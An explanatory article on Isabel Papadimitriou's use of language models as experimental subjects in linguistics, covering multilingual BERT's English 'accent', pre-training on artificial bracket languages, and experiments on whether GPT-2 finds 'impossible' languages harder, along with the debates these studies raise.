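# Isabel Papadimitriou's Use of Language Models to Study Linguistic Structure

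## Language models as experimental subjects, and the rival views

Isabel Papadimitriou is a computational linguist who studies human language by running experiments on neural language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She earned her doctorate in computer science at Stanford University under Dan Jurafsky, then held a research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute. She joined the linguistics department of the University of British Columbia as an assistant professor in September 2025.

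Linguists disagree about what they can learn from language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?*, Noam Chomsky's school, which holds that humans have innate mental machinery devoted to language, dominated theoretical linguistics for half a century. Today's language models produce fluent text even though their engineers built in no such machinery. Some linguists think they can learn nothing about people from this, while others think it makes much of linguistic theory unnecessary. Papadimitriou is among those in between, who treat the models as laboratory subjects.

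### What a language model learns, and how to measure it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words, or pieces of words, from their context. It contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values, so its first predictions are nonsense. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares its prediction for the next word with the word that actually follows, and changes the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After enough repetitions, the network gives "mat" a high probability after "The cat sat on the" and gives "of" almost none, even though no one has labeled the nouns or subjects in the text.

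The network encodes each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, to make its predictions. These vectors are the model's representations, and their geometry carries information about language. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives a famous example from Word2Vec, an older and simpler network. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Word2Vec had one fixed vector per word, but current models compute a new one for each context, so "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

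Any learner also has inductive biases, which make it favour some generalisations over others before it has seen the data that would decide between them. Suppose a learner has met only short questions such as "Is the dog hungry?". Two rules fit: move the first "is" to the front, or move the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first produces an ungrammatical question. The learner's bias determines which rule it applies there. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a 2018 experiment in which recurrent networks, an older design, learned the first rule, and a 2025 experiment in which a different training objective led models to learn the second from the same data.

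The usual measure of how well a model has learned a language is perplexity. For a text of N words it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each word in light of the words before it. If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely words every time. Lower is better. The term −ln p for a single word is that word's surprisal, which is useful when an experimenter cares about one spot in a sentence and not the whole text.

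### Papadimitriou's case

Biologists can intervene on mice, but linguists cannot raise a child on an altered language, and no other species has language for them to study. "There's no animal model of language," Papadimitriou told Quanta Magazine, adding that language models are the first thing on which such interventions can be done. In UBC Faculty of Arts' *Meet the new faculty in Arts 2025-26*, she describes the models as a testbed for experiments that are impossible in humans, and as a way to widen the range of hypotheses about how people learn language.

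Papadimitriou gives language models two roles, which she set out in a January 2025 talk, *What can language models teach us about structure in human language?*. As empirical testbeds, they let a researcher change a learner's starting point or input and measure the effect, as in her structural injection experiments and her experiments with "impossible" languages. As working examples, they show one way a linguistic process could be represented, as in her studies of how models encode grammatical subjects. In the same talk she called language models "hypothesis generators", both for how the mind might represent language and for the biases that might make language learnable.

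That is a modest claim, and she has been blunt about its limits. On one slide of her 2022 keynote, *What we can learn about language from exploring multilingual language models*, she asked "Can we really prove anything?" and answered "No". She goes ahead because, in her view, a trained model is a concrete theory of how to model a language, one that nobody designed and that may contain possibilities linguists had not considered.

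Papadimitriou argued in *What can language models teach us about human language?* (November 2023) that earlier language software often implemented a particular linguistic theory, so analysing the software could only recover that theory. A language model does not implement any one theory. Any grammatical organisation found inside it came from the data, the training objective and the general design of the network, so it can surprise researchers. The argument seems right, but a model with no built-in grammatical theory still has built-in assumptions. The way software divides text into pieces and the left-to-right order of prediction both shape what a network learns, and a finding about a model may be a finding about those choices.

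In the 2023 talk, Papadimitriou concedes two large differences between models and people. Models are unconstrained learners, and they work in a continuous space of very many dimensions. A third difference is that the leading models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. Her method is partly a response to the first two. She gives a network a bias that theorists care about before it learns a human language, and she maps where the network represents a known grammatical property in the high-dimensional space.

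Papadimitriou uses the tools of natural language processing (NLP), the engineering field that builds language software, to study which conditions let a system learn a given piece of grammar, whereas an NLP engineer typically wants to know whether a system works and how to improve it. Her aim affects both her choice of model and what counts as a good result. For the impossible-language study, she and her co-authors chose small networks modelled on GPT-2, which dates from 2019, partly because small networks need less training data and are in that respect a little more like people. Where an engineer looks for a high score, she compares two conditions that are alike except for one feature, so a model's poor performance in one of them can be the most informative outcome.

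### An accent that average scores miss

*Multilingual BERT has an accent* (Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky, 2022) tests whether English grammar affects how multilingual BERT handles Spanish and Greek. The model is a single network trained on many languages at once, with more English in its training data than any other language. BERT-type models predict a word from the words on both sides of it, not only those before.

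The method needs a construction that a language allows in two forms, one parallel to English and one not. Spanish speakers can include a subject pronoun, as in *Ella decide...* ("She decides..."), or leave it out, as in *Habita en Perú* ("Lives in Peru"). English nearly always requires the pronoun. Greek allows the verb to come before its subject, so a sentence in a football report can translate word for word as "The score of the game opened Wayne Rooney". Both forms are correct in each language, and fluent speakers choose between them based on context.

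From treebanks, which are collections of real sentences annotated for grammar, the team extracted 283 Spanish sentences with a subject pronoun and 2,656 without, then 1,446 Greek sentences with the subject first and 425 with the verb first. They did not rewrite sentences from one form into the other, because altered sentences tend to sound awkward and the study was about fluency. For each model they computed a ratio:

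$$r = \frac{\text{average probability of the English-like sentences}}{\text{average probability of the other sentences}}$$

The team used one word to represent the construction, because a whole sentence contains a lot of irrelevant material. In Spanish they used the main verb, and in Greek whichever of the subject and verb came first. They then compared the multilingual model's ratio with that of a monolingual model, BETO for Spanish and GreekBERT for Greek, which they assumed was free of English influence.

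To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Spanish-only model gives the target verbs an average probability of 0.30 in sentences with pronouns and 0.40 in sentences without, a ratio of 0.75. The multilingual model gives 0.20 in both, a ratio of 1. The multilingual model is worse at both kinds of sentence, which an ordinary accuracy score would show. Only comparing the ratios shows that it is worse by a larger factor on sentences without pronouns, the kind that is unlike English.

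The multilingual model's ratio was significantly higher in both languages. It favored explicit pronouns in Spanish and subject-before-verb order in Greek more than the monolingual models did. Papadimitriou and colleagues say the effect would barely change performance on the tasks researchers usually use to compare multilingual models. Those are mostly classification tasks, and a model can classify Greek texts correctly even if it predicts poorly when a Greek writer would put the verb first.

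The team compared ratios of logits, the raw scores a network produces before it converts them into probabilities, instead of ratios of probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves a model's predictions unchanged but changes the ratio, so ratios from two different networks are not strictly comparable. The direction of the result is the same across two languages and two constructions, which supports the finding, but the size of the gap means little. The cause is also unsettled. English may have shaped the space that the other languages share, or the Spanish and Greek training text may have been full of translations from English. The test also requires a good monolingual model as a control, so it cannot be used on the poorly documented languages where the problem is likely to be worst.

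Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) later applied the same approach to a task that models fail, in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*. They used ten Linguistics Olympiad puzzles in which the solver works out an unfamiliar number system. The team varied one thing at a time to find out why models did badly, which a benchmark score would not show. They found that the obstacle was the unspoken arithmetic. "Twenty-three", for example, means twenty plus three but contains no word for "plus". OpenAI's o1-mini performed at ceiling when familiar symbols such as + were written in, but an invented word for "plus" did not reliably help. Neither o1-mini nor even the older GPT-4 had trouble with simple tests of other features, such as the base of the number system.

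This result dates from June 2025 and rests on o1-mini and a small DeepSeek model, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Failures of this sort do not last long. Futrell and Mahowald gave Claude Opus 4.6 an invented-word grammar puzzle that critics had used to argue that models fail to grasp linguistic structure. It gave the intended answer, with a sensible caveat about how the invented verb might work, though this was only one prompt and a different kind of puzzle. The number study's diagnosis may last if the same contrast between spoken and unspoken operators turns up in other learners.

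### Do the models matter to linguistics at all?

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) reject the use of language models in linguistics most directly. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, they call the models "useless for linguistics". In their view, a language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, with phrases inside phrases, and those structures determine meaning. Strings of words are only the system's linear output, so they argue that a model trained on the statistics of strings learns the wrong thing. They argue that models also learn in the wrong way, since children build structures for which they have heard no relevant examples, while models need enormous amounts of text. Children also pass through stages in which they systematically use constructions that adults around them never produce, and they see nothing similar in the way models learn.

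Other sceptics have an argument that would hold even if models mastered language perfectly. They compare neural networks to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and predicted the planets well by adding circles upon circles, called epicycles. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so their success was no evidence of how planets really move. If neural networks can likewise fit any pattern, their success with language is no evidence of how language works. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, set this argument out fairly before rejecting it.

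Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who have both written papers with Papadimitriou, answer the point about strings in their reply to 25 commentaries, including Bolhuis's. They argue that a system that learns from strings isn't necessarily limited to representing strings. Children learn from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a given model has hierarchical structure inside it. I think the reply successfully answers the claim that models *cannot* have such structure, but it leaves open how much of it they have.

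The point about data is harder to dismiss, but it applies unevenly. Many of the models in linguistic research are small, and Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity to train one costs about 36 cents. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 13, the best entries did about as well on some tests of grammar as models trained on trillions of words. But many of them trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times, which no child does. The objection from child development remains largely unanswered. Futrell and Mahowald treat it as a subject for research, and so concede that current models do not learn language the way a child does.

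Some researchers take the opposite extreme and argue that models have made traditional theory dispensable. The best known is the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) presents his argument that models acquire sophisticated syntax and meaning from prediction alone, with no built-in grammar, and that this badly weakens the "poverty of the stimulus" argument that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate help. Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything go further, arguing that models outperform existing theories at predicting people's judgements about which verbs fit which sentence patterns. If the complexity of language arises from vast numbers of small interactions, as in a financial market or an ant colony, there may be no short, elegant theory of it, and the demand for one may have held the field back.

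One problem with this position is that a model may explain little even if it predicts everything. Such a model does not explain why human languages share the properties they do. Researchers who look inside models also need the concepts that this position would discard, because someone who had never heard of grammatical subjects would not think to look for them.

Futrell and Mahowald hold that models inform linguistic theory without replacing it. Their favourite precedent is vision. Futrell (2026) points out in slides from January that networks trained on natural images develop edge detectors much like those in the visual cortex of monkeys. This helped to explain edge detection as a product of what vision is for, the statistics of natural images and general principles of efficient processing, even though the same networks fail to capture much else about sight. Language models could play a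 similar part as systems to compare with the human one. Critics doubt that this is a middle position, and two of them, Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, call the centrism "an illusion". Their charge has some support, since Futrell and Mahowald do count the models as a success for theories that derive grammar from patterns of use, and not yet for Chomsky's. The analogy with vision is also incomplete, because neuroscientists knew the stages of the visual system well enough to match them to layers of a network, and no comparable map of language in the brain exists.

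To define what a language model can show, Suzuki and Sugawara distinguish a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows one way something could come about, from a "how-actually" explanation, which identifies the mechanism that does bring it about. They compare language models to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters on a grid move until a modest share of their neighbours, such as a third, are of their own kind, and the grid ends up sharply divided. This refutes the belief that segregation *must* come from strong prejudice, though it does not explain how any real city became segregated. Similarly, if a language model acquires some piece of grammar without an innate constraint, that constraint is not strictly necessary for acquiring it, provided the learning conditions are a credible stand-in for the real ones. To explain what people actually do, a model would have to receive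 input like a child's, predict human behaviour broadly and correspond to the brain in its internal workings. Current models fall short on all of these. For example, they underestimate how much readers slow down at sentences that lead them into a wrong first reading.

The "how-possibly" standard is the most useful yardstick for Papadimitriou's programme because it fits her most careful statements. Her term "hypothesis generator" means nearly the same thing in plainer language. She is not always so careful in her talks. In a 2023 talk, she asks what a language learner needs to start from and marks an answer with a tick, based only on experiments with networks. That answer is a result about networks, but it remains a hypothesis about children until it is tested in them.

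Much of this disagreement is about three questions that experiments on models can address, if not settle. The first is what structure a learner needs before it is exposed to a human language. Chomsky's followers expect something specific to language, while Futrell and Mahowald expect softer preferences, many of them also useful for other tasks. The second is which patterns are hard for models to learn. The epicycle argument works only if models learn any pattern about as easily as any other, including patterns that no human language has. The third is what a trained model represents. If its vectors hold something that behaves like a grammatical subject across languages and sentence types, it becomes much harder to maintain that the model has learned only strings.

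## Which prior training makes human language easier to learn

In 2002, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the part of the language faculty found only in humans might consist of recursion alone, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind. In "The man that the dog bit hired a lawyer", a clause about a dog sits inside a phrase about a man. This produces nested dependencies, in which the link between "dog" and "bit" lies inside the link between "man" and "hired".

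Language also has crossing dependencies. In "Anna told Ben that she had lost his keys", the link from "Anna" to "she" overlaps the link from "Ben" to "his", and neither contains the other. Swiss German has crossing links in its grammar, because several nouns can come before their verbs, with the nouns and verbs in the same order. In 1985 the linguist Stuart Shieber used such sentences to prove that a context-free grammar, the standard kind of grammar for nesting, cannot describe Swiss German.

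Few linguists doubt that both patterns exist. Papadimitriou asks which one gives a learner the better start. She uses a method called structural injection, in which a network is trained first on an artificial language with one chosen structure and then on a human language.

### Music, Java and brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) used an early version of the method in *Learning Music Helps You Read*. They worked with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained each LSTM on one kind of data, froze the weights that combine words in sequence, and then trained only its word vectors on Spanish. Every data source had its own vocabulary, so the English "Chile" and the Spanish "Chile" were unrelated symbols. Anything the network had learned about connecting words therefore had to come from the first stage.

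Networks first trained on randomly ordered Spanish words reached a perplexity of 493 on Spanish (lower is better). Those first trained on classical piano music reached 256, and those first trained on Java code reached 139. Human languages lowered perplexity further, to 108 for Japanese, 61 for Portuguese and 52 for Spanish itself. Music helped more than random words even though the music corpus has only 310 distinct symbols and is less than a quarter as long. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) also reports that music helps, and suggests that a theme returning late in a piece gives practice at the long-range tracking that subject-verb agreement needs. But music has many kinds of structure, so it is hard to tell which helps.

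Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also built two artificial languages in which every symbol appears twice, once to open a pair and once to close it. The pairs nest in one language, while in the other each pair closes at a random distance, independent of the other pairs, so pairs can cross. Training on the two languages led to almost the same perplexity, 171 for the nested pairs and 170 for the others. They concluded that recursion was sufficient for the gain but not necessary, and that an ability to "look back" at one related symbol was about as useful.

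The comparison was flawed because the non-nested language contained information about Spanish that the nested one lacked. The distances in the non-nested language came from a collection of real Spanish sentences, while those in the nested language came from a weighted coin flip.

### Four artificial languages

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, removed this flaw and switched to a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer can look directly at any earlier word in its input. The procedure has four steps:

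1. Start with an untrained network the size of GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers.
2. Generate a billion tokens of an artificial language with 500 distinct symbols, and train the network on them for 5,000 steps.
3. Replace the 500 symbols with the 50,257 word pieces of GPT-2's vocabulary. Each new word piece gets a vector copied at random from one of the old symbols. The copies say nothing about what any word means, but another study that Papadimitriou co-wrote had found that they work far better than fresh random vectors.
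4. Train the network on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque, and measure its perplexity on text it has not met.

The artificial languages are as follows. In the first two, 250 symbols serve as opening brackets and 250 as their closing partners.

| Language | Short example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| NEST | `(1 (2 )2 (3 )3 )1` | Only the most recently opened bracket can close |
| CROSS | `(1 (2 (3 )1 )2 )3` | Every bracket must close, in any order |
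| REP | `17 4 92 17 4 92` | A random run of symbols, then the same run again (ten symbols long in the experiment) |
| RAND | `17 230 4 92 4 311` | None |

A program can handle NEST by storing the opening brackets in a stack, a memory where each new item goes on top and only the top item can be removed. After `(1 (2 (3`, the top item is 3, so the only closing bracket that can come next is `)3`. The program that generates NEST closes a bracket with probability 0.51, so a network that tracks the stack can give `)3` a probability of 0.51 and spread the rest over the opening brackets.

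In CROSS, `)1`, `)2` and `)3` are all possible after the same three symbols, so the top of the stack does not determine which comes next. The best a network can do is track every open bracket and estimate how likely each is to close, given how long it has been open.

Those estimates depend on the distances between partners, which Papadimitriou and Jurafsky drew from the distances in NEST. Without this control, CROSS might have had longer links than NEST, and a better result could have come from practice at remembering things for longer. Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, measured the effect of length by building versions of a non-nested language with different maximum lengths. Even with matched lengths, NEST and CROSS differ in difficulty, because the next closing bracket is harder to predict in CROSS.

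CROSS gave the best results in all three human languages, followed by NEST, then REP, then RAND. Even REP was much better than no structure. REP's links also cross, because each symbol pairs with its copy exactly ten places later. It still did worse than NEST, so crossing alone was not enough to make a good starting point.

The team then mixed the two bracket languages by letting a small share of brackets in mostly nested text close at a sampled distance, regardless of the nesting around them. Compared with pure NEST, perplexity on human language was an average of 5 points lower with 1% of such brackets and 9 points lower with 10%. This fits the common view among linguists that human grammar is largely recursive with some crossing links.

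In her 2023 talk, Papadimitriou ticked "complex, crossing links" as the answer. She connected them with meaning, reference and discourse, where links often cross. That connection is a conjecture, because the brackets have no meaning and the experiment could not show whether CROSS had helped with pronouns or with something else.

A last experiment tested the effect of word frequency. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/(r + 2.7). Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained networks on symbols in random order, either all equally frequent or with frequencies that followed Zipf's law. The Zipfian training helped more with learning human language afterwards, even though the symbols had no connection with the later vocabulary, so the weights outside the word vectors must have kept some trace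 of the distribution. Neither version led to good performance, though, and combining Zipfian frequencies with bracket structure helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### From networks to children

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky repeat her caveat that such experiments prove nothing about human minds. They also call perplexity a coarse measure. A lower score may reflect better grammar, better guesses about topic, or both. The experiments also use text from Wikipedia, which is very different from what a small child hears.

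Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, used more realistic input. They trained small transformers on 10 million words, about three-quarters of them from transcribed speech, and tested the transformers on four kinds of grammar used in the "poverty of the stimulus" argument. One is forming questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?". With no bracket training, the transformers chose the grammatical question about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Children learn to form such questions sometime between the ages of three and six.

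The team then tried three ways of giving the network a helpful bias, including training it first on crossing brackets. The biases improved the network's grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four hard cases. This considerably weakens the inference from networks to children, because the argument for innate grammar rests on cases like these.

The hypothesis of Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch also concerns what a learner must be able to do, while the experiment compares how much different kinds of prior training help. A network trained first on CROSS still encounters plenty of recursion in Wikipedia and may learn it there, so the experiment cannot show that a learner could acquire language without the capacity for recursion. It does count against the idea that practice with recursion is the only useful preparation, at least for this kind of network.

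### Does crossing really beat nesting?

The ranking of CROSS and NEST has not been consistent across studies. In *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) first repeated the 2020 design, in which each pair is the same symbol twice, and found no consistent difference between nested and non-nested pairs. They then used two different symbols for each pair, to better match words such as "I" and "am". With this change, transformers reached a lower perplexity on English after nested pairs (160.6) than after non-nested ones (175.7), and LSTMs also did better on average with nesting.

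NEST and CROSS also use two different symbols, so that detail cannot explain why the 2023 study found the opposite. Link length might explain it, because Ri and Tsuruoka arranged their non-nested pairs at random within a sentence, which probably made the links longer than in the nested version. They also froze the network after the first stage.

Chance is another possible explanation. The error bars in the 2023 study come from repeating the training on human language five times, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the artificial stage were repeated too. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) ran both stages three times for each setup, with six European languages and networks of several sizes. The same setup often helped in one run and hurt in another. For their smallest networks, I count a gain in all three runs for 20 of 48 combinations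 of human language, artificial language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces). English was the most reliable, with gains in all three runs for seven of its eight combinations.

The results depended heavily on the tokenizer. With Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, 15 of 24 combinations gave consistent gains, and nesting usually beat crossing. With Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, only 5 of 24 did, and neither type of bracket was clearly better. The team wrote their brackets as numbers, which Gemma's tokenizer splits into digits. A network using it has to combine the digits to identify each bracket before it can match any, which may be why it gained less.

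Riazhskykh and colleagues also expected crossing brackets to help most with languages that have many crossing dependencies in their grammar, but they found no stable relationship. This is only mild evidence against Papadimitriou's reading, because six European languages are a small sample and her reading concerns links of meaning and discourse as well as grammar. In 2025, however, Nalin Kumar and colleagues found that CROSS did better than NEST, so the evidence is mixed.

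### Bracket training as a way to save data

Engineers took up the method because brief training on brackets could make a network learn faster and so need less text. They call this "pre-pretraining" because it comes before the main training, or pretraining.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a network with a billion parameters, or weights, on 1.63 billion tokens of English web text. A second network, which first trained on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, did equally well after 1.10 billion tokens in total:

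$$1 - \frac{1.10}{1.63} \approx 33\%$$

In a smaller network, training on random strings made later learning worse, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. Local patterns alone do not explain it either. The team generated imitation text with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples as the bracket language, and it helped less than the real brackets. They also identified the half of the attention heads, the components that look back at earlier words, that the network used most for brackets. After training the network on English, they switched off the other half. The network still predicted English better than when they kept a random half, so it had evidently reused some of its components for brackets to process English.

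Hu and colleagues agree that CROSS is a good language to start from, but they give a different reason. They argue that a useful artificial language must have hierarchical structure *and* be easy for a transformer to learn in a way that carries over to longer strings. NEST meets the first condition, but is harder to learn in this sense. CROSS belongs to a family of languages called *k*-Shuffle Dyck, in which *k* types of bracket each balance separately while the types cross freely. To check a string, a network needs only a running count for each type *b*:

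$$d_b(i) = \text{openings of type } b \text{ up to position } i \;-\; \text{closings of type } b \text{ up to position } i$$

A string is valid if no count ever falls below zero and every count ends at zero, so `(1 (2 )1 )2` is valid. Transformers are good at this kind of simple counting. In NEST the same string is invalid, even though its counts meet both conditions, because the network must also track the order in which the brackets opened.

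On this account, CROSS does well partly because it suits transformers, so its success is weak evidence about children. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky treat CROSS as free of recursion, while Hu and colleagues call it hierarchical because each type of bracket, taken alone, can nest. Hu and colleagues' clearest evidence that crossing alone is not enough comes from a language in which the second half of each string copies the first. All its links cross, yet training on it made English harder to learn.

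Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, based their artificial language on three operations from Chomsky's Minimalist Program: Merge, which combines items into phrases; Agree, which matches features such as singular and plural; and Move, which shifts an item and leaves a trace in its old position. The language has this structure but no actual words. It saved 29% of training, the same as crossing brackets in their tests, and removing any of the three operations made the final result worse. A simplified version saved 31%, but results varied by about 6 percentage points between runs, so the three languages are effectively tied.

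Pure nesting with a single type of bracket gave no consistent gain in the same study. This is weak evidence against the 2020 conclusion that recursion is sufficient for a gain, because the single-bracket language is much simpler than NEST, which has 250 types of bracket. Mita and colleagues think the gain depends on how easily a network can find the other end of a link. In `( [ ( ] ) )`, the first `)` could close either of two open brackets. The simplified language puts a marker next to each link, which narrows the search. It also breaks Hu and colleagues' rule about what transformers learn easily, yet works at least as well as crossing brackets.

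Although the full language comes from syntactic theory, training on it did not improve the networks' grammar. They scored 75.5% on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, compared with 75.8% without the extra training.

The largest study to date makes the link with grammar look weaker still. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested networks of up to 7 billion parameters, some trained on as many as 100 billion tokens. Crossing brackets still helped, saving at least 21 billion tokens on one mixture of text at 3 billion parameters. A smaller gain remained at 7 billion.

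The team compared 12 combinations of network size and training text, and only one showed a stable gain on the grammar test. But in all 12, networks became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, and that gain was stable in seven. Predicting the successive states of a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule, a task with no grammar, helped about as much as bracket matching. Both tasks require the network to look up a particular earlier position. Training networks to remove duplicates from a list, which requires only a record of what has already appeared, did serious harm.

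Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that this training teaches networks to retrieve information from far back in a text, and that earlier authors were wrong to attribute its benefit to a bias towards grammar. Their account fits most of the evidence, but copying a string also requires looking up a particular earlier symbol, and Hu and colleagues found that training on copying did harm, though in a much smaller network.

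If retrieval is the main benefit, Papadimitriou's 2020 suggestion about looking back at one related symbol was closer to the truth than her 2023 answer. Several studies have now found that networks benefit from practice with linked symbols, and that the links need not be nested. Much less evidence supports the claim that crossing links are the best preparation, and almost none so far supports the idea that they help because meaning and discourse have the same structure.

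## Whether language models find impossible languages harder

In a 2023 essay for The New York Times, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language has rules that linguists think no human language could have, such as putting "not" after the third word of every sentence.

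If they are right, the comparison with Ptolemy's epicycles holds, and a model's success with English does little to explain why human languages are the way they are. On Chomsky's account, children learn quickly because innate limits stop them from considering most of the rules that would fit what they hear. A learner without those limits would master a word-counting language just as well as English.

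Little evidence supported the claim. Chomsky and his allies cited one experiment, from 2020, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural versions of English, some with partly reversed sentences. The networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

The evidence about people is also limited. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers taught Epun, an invented language with "impossible" elements, to one man with an exceptional gift for languages. In another, people learned real and impossible rules of a foreign language and then had their brains scanned. The two kinds of rule engaged different brain regions, but Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learned the impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

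### One sentence in eleven versions

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim by altering English text according to fixed rules and training a new network on each version. The table shows what the main rules do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three pieces, and most of the rules move pieces rather than whole words.

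| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NoShuffle (control) | None | `He cleans his very messy books he lf .` |
| LocalShuffle | Reorder each block of three pieces in the same way | `his He cleans books very messy . he lf` |
| EvenOddShuffle | Every other piece, then the rest | `He his messy he . cleans very books lf` |
| DeterministicShuffle | One fixed order for each sentence length | `cleans He messy books he lf very . his` |
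| NondeterministicShuffle | A new random order for every sentence | `messy books his he very . lf He cleans` |
| NoReverse (control) | Insert a marker, R, at a random place | `He cleans his very messy books R he lf .` |
| PartialReverse | Reverse everything after R | `He cleans his very messy books R . lf he` |
| FullReverse | Reverse everything | `. lf he R books messy very his cleans He` |
| NoHop (control) | Replace the verb's ending with a marker, S for singular or P for plural | `He clean S his very messy books he lf .` |
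| TokenHop | Put the marker four pieces after the verb | `He clean his very messy books S he lf .` |
| WordHop | Put the marker four words after the verb | `He clean his very messy books he lf S .` |

Each family has its own control because the markers themselves affect perplexity. No model can predict where a randomly placed R will appear, for example, so some of the difference in perplexity between FullReverse and plain English would come from the marker rather than the reversal.

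The team trained GPT-2-small networks from scratch on the 100-million-word BabyLM collection, with five runs per language. Each run lasted 3,000 steps, or 10 to 12 passes through the text.

### Three experiments

The first experiment compared perplexity on 10,000 unseen sentences. The controls had the lowest perplexity in every family. NondeterministicShuffle was the hardest language, followed by DeterministicShuffle and LocalShuffle, which became easier as its blocks became smaller. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the team called the differences among the hop languages "quite minimal".

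Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, later trained GPT-2 on most of the same languages and published exact figures. Perplexity was 23.2 for English, 36.8 for DeterministicShuffle and 42.7 for NondeterministicShuffle. It was 21.2 for FullReverse and 21.0 for its control. Their hop results were further apart, at 32.1 for WordHop and 24.3 for NoHop, perhaps because they used only about a tenth as much text.

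Perplexity averages over whole sentences, and a hop rule affects one marker per verb. The second experiment therefore measured surprisal at the marker alone. It also compared the marker with the piece that would come next if the marker were missing. For NoHop, the comparison after "He clean" is

$$-\log_2 p(\text{his}) - \bigl(-\log_2 p(\text{S})\bigr)$$

If a model gives S a probability of 1/2 and "his" a probability of 1/32, the difference is 5 − 1 = 4 bits. A large difference means the model gives the marker a much higher probability than the other word at that point.

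Throughout training, NoHop had the lowest marker surprisal and the largest difference. TokenHop generally came second, ahead of WordHop, which makes sense because GPT-2 processes tokens and has no direct access to words.

The third experiment examined the networks' internal processing. The team ran a network on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the plural version, and checked whether the network now preferred the plural marker. In all three hop languages, information about number stayed at the subject's position for about three layers and then moved to the position just before the marker. The NoHop networks reached nearly 100% on this test earlier in training. So GPT-2 learns to count four words, using much the same internal mechanism as in NoHop, but it learns more slowly. This contradicts the claim of "equal facility", but also shows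 that GPT-2 has no hard limit of the kind Chomsky attributes to children.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2's bias comes from information locality, the tendency of words that help predict one another to appear close together. In English, "very" is a good clue that an adjective is coming, usually as the next word. Shuffling separates such pairs. They trace the bias to GPT-2's training task, predicting each piece of text from the earlier ones. They also cite earlier arguments that locality arises in people because they process language bit by bit, in real time.

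This fits the ranking well. In LocalShuffle, smaller blocks keep neighbours closer together and were easier to learn. Full reversal keeps all neighbours adjacent, and it did little harm. But because reversal preserves locality, locality cannot explain why reversed languages would be impossible for people.

It is also unclear why distance should matter so much to a transformer, which has direct access to every earlier word. The usual explanation in people is that a listener has partly forgotten the first word of a pair by the time the second arrives. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, argue that models have no such memory limit, so there is no reason to assume that shuffled languages are more impossible for a model than reversed ones. They suggest that heavily disturbed text simply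 matches a model's training data less well. Their objection about memory stands, but this suggestion cannot explain the 2024 ranking, since each network was trained only on its own language.

LSTMs add to the puzzle because they keep only a running summary of the preceding text, so they should have more trouble with long distances. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 and LSTMs on natural English, reversed English and a version in which the position of "not" depends on whether the number of words is odd or even. GPT-2 did best on natural English, while the LSTMs did about equally well on all three. With only one run per condition, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with Mitchell and Bowers's result for recurrent networks and suggests that the advantage for natural language depends on the network's design.

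### Are the hard languages just complicated?

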